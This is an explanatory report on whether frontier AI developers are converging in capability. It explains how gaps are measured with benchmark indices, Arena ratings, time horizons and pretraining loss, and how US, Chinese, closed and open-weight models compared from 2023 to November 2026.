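# Convergence among frontier AI developers: what it shows about progress and racing

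## What convergence means and how a gap between developers is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, and a *frontier developer* is one of the handful of companies that train models at or near it. In the United States, these include OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are mostly some months behind. Companies keep some models to themselves, so public comparisons nearly always concern the *released frontier*, which counts only models that outsiders can use.

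*Convergence* means that the gap in capability between the leading developer and those behind it is shrinking. In early 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead. By March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another on a popular ranking of chatbots, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

Convergence could have several causes. Progress at the frontier may be slowing, which makes it easier for followers to catch up. Techniques may be spreading faster from the developer that found them to its rivals, a process called *diffusion*. Every developer may be running into the same limits on chips, electricity and data. Some of the narrowing may also come from the tests, which can give strong models similar scores even when their abilities differ. The cause matters for safety. A leader that stops for three months to test a model keeps most of its lead if its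 rivals need a year to catch up, but loses all of it if they need three months. A chart of converging scores could look the same in both cases.

### Distance in points and distance in time

The *score gap* is the difference between two developers' results on the same test or index at the same date. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. If both developers' progress slows, the score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same, so a smaller score gap doesn't necessarily mean the follower is catching up. Similarly, when two cyclists slow down on a hill, the distance between them shrinks even if the second rider remains the same number of seconds behind.

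A score gap can be calculated by subtraction, but measuring a lag requires a history of the frontier and a rule for deciding when a follower has "reached" a level. The choice of rule changes the result considerably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) with the frontier from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the old record, the average rose to six months.

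A lag also can't be measured until the rival catches up. If the leader reached a new level last week, nobody can yet know how long its rivals will need to reach it.

### Test percentages and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest measure of capability is a model's score on a benchmark, which is the percentage it gets right of a fixed set of questions or tasks. The score gap between two models is the difference between their scores, in percentage points. But a score cannot go above 100%, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Benchmarks that could rank the models of 2023 are therefore usually too easy to rank those of 2026.

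Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale that Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks together. The statistical method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. The expected score is then

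$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Some models have taken several of the same tests, which makes it possible to put the benchmarks and models on one scale. A 2023 model and a 2026 model can then be compared even if they share no useful test.

A gap in percentage points means little by itself because benchmarks differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point difference in capability is therefore a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

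The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so 20 points is the distance between those two models. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, the 90% interval around the score of a top model such as GPT-5.6 Sol spanned nearly six points, so a gap of one or two points between leaders may not reflect a real difference.

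### Votes between pairs of answers

The ranking in the Stanford survey works without an answer key. On the Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Many such votes yield an *Arena rating* for each model, on the pattern of chess ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post with which a research group launched the site, gives the rule that connects ratings to votes: a logistic curve with base 10. With the chess scale of 400 points, the probability that model A beats model B is

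$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* stands for each model's rating. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 25 points gives about 54%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only differences count, since adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every probability as it was. In fact Arena, the company that now runs the site, does add 1,000, to bring the numbers into the range familiar from chess.

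Chess ratings change after every game and give more weight to recent games, which suits players who improve or decline. A finished AI model's ability doesn't change, at least in principle. In December 2023, in another post titled *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes fixed ability, fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

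However, companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. When LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, the March 2023 version rated 1201 and the June version 1152. By the formula, voters should prefer the older version about 57% of the time, though LMSYS warned that the mix of voters might have shifted between the two periods. The 49-point gap between these versions is more than twice the 22 points that separated the first and fourth companies in March 2026.

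Arena ratings and ECI scores are both based on a logistic curve in the difference between two numbers. In the Arena, a voter judges one model against another, while the ECI measures a model against a test. A model can please voters without getting harder problems right, so the two scales can differ on who is ahead or by how much.

### Task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports capability in units of time. Its staff find out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is the model's *time horizon*. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the task takes a person,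 and the model may finish much sooner.

Time horizons have grown by doubling, so subtracting one from another gives a poor score gap. Take an illustrative leader at 16 hours and a follower at 8. If both double on schedule they will stand at 32 and 16, and the difference in hours will have grown from 8 to 16 although the follower is exactly one doubling behind, as before. The sensible gap is the number of doublings, and the lag follows from it:

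$$\text{lag} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{leader}}}{H_{\text{follower}}}\right)$$

where *H* is the time horizon. How long one doubling lasts has changed. METR's original estimate was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, which put the figure for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. A follower one doubling behind would trail by seven months at the old pace and by half that at the newer one.

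### Pretraining loss

The remaining measure, *pretraining loss*, applies to a model before it becomes a product. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity on another scale, as *e* raised to the power of the loss. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a guess among four equally likely options.

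In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and published OpenAI's figures. Such figures can show how fast one developer is progressing, but not yet how far apart two developers are. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve but used different data and units, and it cautioned that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Different ways of cutting text into tokens also change the score, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

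Pretraining loss also misses a large part of what makes a finished model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

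### How score gap, lag and speed fit together

On any scale where the frontier rises at a fairly steady rate, a simple relation connects the two kinds of distance. Write *L*(*t*) for the leader's score at time *t*. A follower with a given lag stands today where the leader stood that long ago, so

$$\text{score gap} = L(t) - L(t-\text{lag}) \approx \text{lag} \times \text{rate of frontier progress}$$

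The numbers in this paragraph and the next are illustrative. Suppose the frontier rises by 16 points a year and the follower is six months behind. The score gap is half of 16, or 8 points. If the frontier slows to 8 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap falls to 4 points. If instead the frontier keeps its speed but techniques spread twice as fast, so that the lag drops to three months, the gap is a quarter of 16, which is also 4 points. Nobody could tell from the score gap alone whether the frontier had slowed or techniques had spread faster.

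Yet the two leaders are in different positions. A leader whose follower is six months behind can hold back a model for three months of safety tests and still be three months ahead. If the follower is only three months behind, the same tests use up the entire lead. The score gap can also shrink while the follower falls further behind in time. If the frontier slows from 16 points a year to 6 while the lag grows from six months to eight, the gap falls from 8 points to 4.

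The relation is approximate because real frontiers move in jumps. On the day a record-breaking model comes out, the score gap leaps, then stays put until somebody releases something else. Averages over several months smooth this out, and with them the relation holds up tolerably well. For the open-weight models of early 2026, Epoch AI found an average score gap of 8 ECI points; at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since September 2024, that implies a lag of about seven months. Epoch's direct measurement under the strict rule was six. (The more forgiving rule, with its four months, allows a follower to count as level while its estimated score is still lower.)

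### What each explanation predicts

Telling the explanations apart therefore requires at least two of the three quantities, preferably the lag and the frontier's speed. Even then, a slowdown may be hard to distinguish from shared limits, because a chip shortage that holds every developer back can also slow the frontier. A breakthrough by one developer provides a further test. If the new method needs more chips and nobody can get more, the leader gains little from it. If the method saves chips, the leader pulls away, and similar stocks of hardware don't help its rivals until they learn how the method works.

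The table lists the predictions for each explanation acting alone. Its numbers are illustrative and continue the example above, starting from 16 points a year and a lag of six months.

| Explanation | Speed of the frontier | Lag | After a breakthrough by one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at the frontier is slowing | Falls, say to 8 points a year | Stays near six months, or grows | The score gap reopens, and rivals take about as long as before to close it |
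| Techniques spread faster | Holds at 16 points a year, or rises | Falls, say to three months | The score gap reopens briefly, and rivals close it sooner than they closed earlier ones |
| Developers face the same limits on inputs | Follows the supply of the scarce input, and slows if that supply grows more slowly | Falls among developers with similar supplies, and stays long for those with much less | Little lead if the method needs more of the scarce input; if it saves that input, a lead that lasts until rivals learn the method |

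## How close the leading developers have been since 2023

Published comparisons cover three gaps: among the leading companies, between American and Chinese models, and between open-weight models and *closed* models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. On the Arena, all three gaps were far smaller in late 2026 than in 2023, but each was wider in November 2026 than at its narrowest.

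### The leading companies

In early 2023 OpenAI's best model rated 1,322 on the Arena and Google's best rated 1,117, according to Stanford HAI. By the Arena's formula, a 205-point lead means voters should prefer OpenAI's model 76.5% of the time. In the 2025 edition of the Stanford survey, about 97 points separated the first developer from the fourth, so the first should have won 64% of its votes against the fourth. By March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. With that 22-point gap, the first should win about 53% of its votes against the fourth.

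Stanford HAI names six companies in its "top tier", but only four were within those 25 points. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek was 79 behind. Some press accounts wrongly put all six within the 25 points.

The order then changed within eight months. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Google first at 1,527, Meta second at 1,512 and Anthropic third at 1,507. In March, Meta's best model was rated 1,335, 168 points behind the leader. Meta had released little of note for a year, and its March rating probably reflected that more than what its researchers could build. It released a new model, Muse Spark, in April.

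Only three companies appear in Arena's top 15, where the lowest rating is 1,493. The next company with a known rating is Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488 in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the rankings. The fourth company's rating was therefore between 1,488 and 1,493, which is 34 to 39 points behind Google. This gap between first and fourth is up from 22 points in March, though some of the increase may be chance, since the leader's rating had a margin of ±10.

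In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, and it warned in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that scores might shift slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 provides a rough check. It was rated 1,503 in both March and November, so scores from the two dates seem comparable.

Companies that are close in everyday chat can be further apart in other work. On Arena's web-development board of 22 November, Anthropic led with 1,824 points, followed by Google (1,769), OpenAI (1,766) and Alibaba (1,751). The 73-point gap between first and fourth corresponds to Anthropic winning 60% of votes against Alibaba. OpenAI ranked third, although it has no model in the top 15 for chat. Arena also has a board for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It scores them with a percentage based on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to try again.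 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 18.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 13.9%.

Leads have also become briefer. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI found. In the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models of four American companies were a little over four points apart: OpenAI's scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At the frontier's recent speed of about 14 points a year, that gap is less than four months of progress. The gap is also well within the scores' uncertainty, since the interval around OpenAI's score alone ran from 155.8 to 167.5.

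### American and Chinese models

In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 on the Arena, five points below OpenAI's o1. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464. Stanford HAI, which puts the gap at 2.7%, nevertheless describes it as "effectively closed".

That percentage is not very informative because it depends on the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every rating. Without them, the same 39-point gap would be 8.4%. The American model's expected share of votes rose from 51% in February 2025 to 56% in March 2026, so the gap was small on both dates but had grown.

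The gap narrowed again in the summer. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier one. IT之家 reported that within days it had entered the Arena's overall top ten and taken first place in web development. IT之家 also reported that in early August Alibaba's new Qwen3.8-max was rated 1,496, which put it 13 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

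A model's first rating is based on few votes, and by late November the ratings had changed. Qwen3.8-max had fallen to 1,484 and Claude Fable 5 to 1,504, while Kimi K3 had risen from 1,485 to 1,488. The later ratings put the gap between the best American and Chinese models of early August at 16 points instead of 13, so the gap did narrow over the summer.

The gap reopened when Google released stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon joined the chat ranking on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon later passed it. On 22 November the American lead was back at 39 points, the same as in March, and IT之家 reported the same figure a week later. The Chinese models' ratings had hardly changed. Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, rated 1,483, which was not measurably better than Kimi K3 given the margins of error.

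The reversal was larger in web development. The Chinese lead in July had become a 29-point deficit by early August, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was rated 1,705 and Kimi K3 1,676. By 22 November Kimi K3 was 165 points behind the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 141 points behind, and Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max narrowed the Chinese deficit to 73.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind comparable OpenAI models. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. The same calculation on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but more than half of that index's weight falls on agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The ECI figure is the better guide to general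 capability, though the score's interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2.

### Closed and open-weight models

In May 2023 the best closed model on the Arena, GPT-4, led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. By August 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had cut the gap to seven points. New closed models, including o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then widened it, and in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, by 49 points. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to at most 24 points in early August, but by late November it had grown to as much as 39.

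The table collects the Arena figures and converts each into the share of votes that the leader should win.

| Comparison | Date | Score gap (points) | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Early 2023 | 205 | 76.5% |
| First and fourth company | 2025 edition of the Stanford survey | About 97 | 64% |
| First and fourth company | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| First and fourth company | November 2026 | 34 to 39 | 55–56% |
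| Best American and best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best American and best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best American and best Chinese model | Early August 2026 | 13 | 52% |
| Best American and best Chinese model | November 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
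| Best closed and best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | Early August 2026 | At most 24 | At most 53% |
| Best closed and best open-weight model | November 2026 | At most 39 | At most 56% |

The ECI also shows the near-tie of 2024. Until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, Epoch AI rated the open model Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a month older. Other lags were much longer, such as the roughly 14 months before DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounds to three, and the average score gap was seven ECI points.

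Epoch AI calls the early 2026 gap of four months and eight points slightly larger than before, but the two lags alone are weak evidence of a trend. The 90% interval around the earlier lag was 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. Epoch also changed its method, averaging the lag over levels of capability in 2025 and over days in 2026.

### Why Epoch equates eight points with four months

At the long-run trend of about 15 ECI points a year, gaining eight points should take 6.4 months, not four. The difference arises because Epoch uses a looser rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

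An ECI score is an estimate that depends somewhat on which benchmark results are included. To measure this variation, Epoch repeatedly draws a random set of results from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials, even if it scores lower in the rest.

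Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. But the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could quite possibly lead in one trial out of 20, which is enough to count as having caught up under Epoch's main rule.

At 15 points a year, four months of progress is five points, so the rule behind the four-month figure in effect leaves out about three of the eight points because they might be noise. Epoch's strict rule gives six months, close to the 6.4 that the trend implies. The strict figure is better for comparison with a trend in points because it counts the whole gap.

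### Private tests and cyber capabilities

The lag also depends on whether developers can see the questions. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is the time from when a closed model first passes a fixed score on a test, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model first does so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on its release in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around then and has grown since.

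Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this tuning, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. But the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the scores. In addition, all the tests classed as reasoning are private, so a lag of eight to ten months may be partly due to reasoning, where open-weight models seem weakest.

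Government testers have measured the lag in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months before it. AISI had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for older open-weight models, so the lag on its tests was shrinking. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

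In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put the cyber lag at six to seven months, this time for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. These lags look much longer than the four months Epoch reported for general capability, but they are close to the six months it gets under its strict rule.

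### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these figures cover only released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (August 2026) reported that the frontier developers had stronger unreleased models, including some they considered too sensitive for public release. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind those developers, although Meta's public ratings were close to the top by then or would be soon.

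Followers hold models back too, if only for a few weeks of testing. What matters is who waits longer. If *h* is the time between a developer completing a model and releasing it, then

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{released lag} + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{follower}}$$

Suppose a follower releases a model five months after the leader released an equally capable one. If the leader had held its finished model back for three months and the follower had held its own back for one, the follower was actually seven months behind. If both waited equally long, the gap between release dates equals the actual gap.

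Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the technical document published with the model, which scaling01 cites. Anthropic released it to selected organisations on 7 April, and the public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, around 9 June. Staff therefore had that level of capability about 15 weeks before the public did, if the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described, which is not certain. Moonshot has published no comparable date for Kimi K3. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing at American companies adds about a month to the real lag.

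Mythos Preview also shows the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking measures of lag. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is backward-looking, since it measures how long ago the leaders were at the level Kimi K3 had reached in July. Mythos Preview doesn't affect that figure, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. A forward-looking lag measures how long a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. By extending trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch and ten months after Anthropic's staff got access to it.

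When the leaders delay releases, the gap between released models can shrink for a while even if the developers' real lead is unchanged. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that this was happening, and that Kimi K3 looked level with the frontier because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which had presumably finished training. Both models reached the Arena in the first days of September. In November, GPT-6 Astra rated about 100 points above Kimi K3 in web development, which fits the argument. The chat ratings fit it less well, because Google's Gemini 4 reopened the gap there, while Claude Fable 5.1 rated no higher than older Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did not make the top 15.

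## How the choice of measure can make a gap shrink

The gap between two models' scores can close even if their abilities are as far apart as before. It can also close on one measure while widening on another, even when both are calculated from the same results. Some of the narrowing since 2023 may therefore be due to how the gap is measured.

### Tests with a ceiling

If two models are one unit apart on a logistic scale like the one behind the ECI, and the slope is 1, they score 50% and 73% on a hard test whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability. On a test four units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to about one, but the weaker model makes 2.7 times as many errors as the stronger one, 18 per thousand questions compared with seven.

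The same thing happens on a single test as models improve. In the table below, both models gain two units of capability from one row to the next and stay one unit apart.

| Weaker model's capability minus the test's difficulty | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Score gap (percentage points) | Weaker model's errors per error of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 1.03 |
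| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Anyone who started watching at the middle row would report rapid convergence, and anyone who stopped there would report a leader pulling away.

Chance also matters more near the ceiling. On a test of 200 questions, the 23-point gap is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), but the one-point gap is no larger than its standard error, so the weaker model could easily score higher.

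Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Lewis (2026) notes in the essay *General capability* that some benchmarks have a highest attainable score below 100% for this reason. Suppose 5% of the answer key is wrong, so correct answers to those questions earn nothing. The scores in the last row become 93.3% and 94.4%, and the weaker model seems to make only 1.2 times as many errors as the stronger one. Epoch AI allows for lower ceilings when it calculates the ECI, but comparing raw percentages does not account for them. Various kinds of flaws are common. When Epoch reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

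### Why cheap models approach the frontier in loss

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small, fixed budget will approach the best models in performance, however fast the leading companies raise their spending. Their starting point is a scaling law, an empirical formula that links pretraining loss to *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

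$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

They set *A* at 1,070, *α* at 0.155 and *L*₀ at 1.7. *L*₀ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent *α* is small, so each further reduction in loss takes a much larger increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper computing, which they put at a factor of 1.4 a year, and from algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same result with less compute), at a factor of 2.8. After *t* years the difference in loss is

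$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_{alg}\,g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_{alg}\,g_h\,g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

where *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, and the three growth factors are those for algorithms, hardware and investment. The difference rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The peak comes at

$$t_{peak} = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\ln g_i}{\ln g_{alg}+\ln g_h}\right)$$

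which is a little over three years with these values. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves the peak to nine or ten years.

The formula also yields the lag, by asking when the frontier developer had the effective compute that the meek developer has now. The lag behaves quite differently from the loss gap:

| Years since equal budgets | Frontier budget per model | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag |
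|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 (the peak) | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

Between the peak and year 15, the gap in loss between the two developers falls by more than four-fifths, while the time lag between them more than quadruples.

The same scaling law applies to competitors much closer in size than a $1,000 developer and Google or OpenAI. If two companies expand at the frontier rate and one always has twice the other's compute, the smaller one stays about three months behind, but their gap in loss shrinks by about a third every year.

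It is less certain that loss is the right measure. When Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap again rose and then fell, though it lasted longer for tasks that need several correct answers in a row. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a harder version of the test, the gap between the best models overall and models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run had narrowed sharply. For models with few parameters, a rough stand-in for a small training budget, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. They also limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data change what a model learns. A very small difference in loss may also decide which of two competing systems wins.

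### Bounded and unbounded measures

Some of the same researchers later asked which other measures would show this convergence. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take any measure *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same effective compute *C*₀ and multiply it each year by *a* and by a larger factor *b*, both above 1. They count the measure as convergent if, for every such pair of growth factors and every starting point,

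$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

On any measure with an upper bound, the gap between the two developers must shrink towards zero, because both scores keep rising towards the same limit. Examples are benchmark percentages and loss with its sign reversed, which can't rise above −*L*₀.

A measure without an upper bound converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

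$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0$$

This result needs the growth condition that the slope of *P* against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls. The double logarithm is the dividing line because it turns exponential growth at two different rates into curves a constant distance apart. Taking one logarithm of the two developers' compute gives roughly *t* log *b* and *t* log *a*, which still move apart. Taking a second leaves a constant difference of log(log *b* / log *a*).

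Few quantities grow as slowly as a double logarithm. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations adds only 0.69 to its double natural logarithm. Capability scales such as the ECI rise roughly in line with a single logarithm of compute, so two developers whose compute grows at different rates would keep moving apart on them indefinitely.

Accuracy on a fixed task and the length of task a model can complete show how close the two kinds of measure are. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each of which must succeed, and a model fails each step with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The number of steps it can complete with overall probability *q* is

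$$n = \frac{\log q}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\log q}{\varepsilon}$$

If a leader fails 0.5% of steps and a follower fails 1%, they succeed on a ten-step task 95.1% and 90.4% of the time. Their 50% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed half the time, are 138 and 69 steps. If both then cut their error rates to a tenth, the follower still makes twice as many errors per step, but the gap on the ten-step task falls from 4.7 percentage points to 0.5, while the gap in horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

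Which of these matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the AI's code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be right. Better models eventually make little difference to that engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and keeps benefiting as models improve.

The theorem describes a limit, though, and gives no date for convergence. Fogelson and colleagues note that on bounded measures the gap first grows before it shrinks, and can stay large for a long time. So the gap could still widen in 2027 on a measure that eventually converges. The theorem also assumes that hardware and algorithmic progress reach everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, followers improve more slowly and convergence takes longer. And if contracts go to whoever is best, the leader can win every time, even when its lead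 is tiny.

### Points, percentages and tuning on the Arena

Stanford HAI put the American lead over China in March 2026 at 2.7%, but the percentage is meaningless because the zero on Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,400 from every rating, the same lead would be 61%. Likewise, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

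Ratios of the strengths underlying such ratings are meaningful because, as Lewis points out, strength has a true zero, which is the strength of a player who loses to everyone. A model's strength is proportional to 10^(rating/400), so a 39-point lead means 25% more strength, or odds of 1.25 to 1 in a vote between the two models.

Ratings have no ceiling, but easy questions from visitors can still shrink the gap between two models. If both answer a question well, the vote is close to a coin toss. Suppose the stronger model would win half of the votes on easy questions and 76.5% on hard ones, the same share OpenAI was expected to win against Google in early 2023. It would lead by 205 points if every question were hard, but by only 37 if one in five were, because it would then win 55% of votes overall.

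Companies can also tune their models to the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few developers could test several private versions on the Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the best result raises the score partly through luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of five points, the highest rating would be about ten points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct that error, but they would not remove the advantage of a style that voters prefer, whether or not the answers are more accurate.

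Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on questions like the Arena's. Tuning may have brought the large companies' ratings closer together if they all learned to please the same voters. But tuning is a poor explanation for the narrower gap between closed and open-weight models, because the closed developers had the most data to tune with.

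### Whether any capability scale has equal units

A rise of one degree means the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has this property. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

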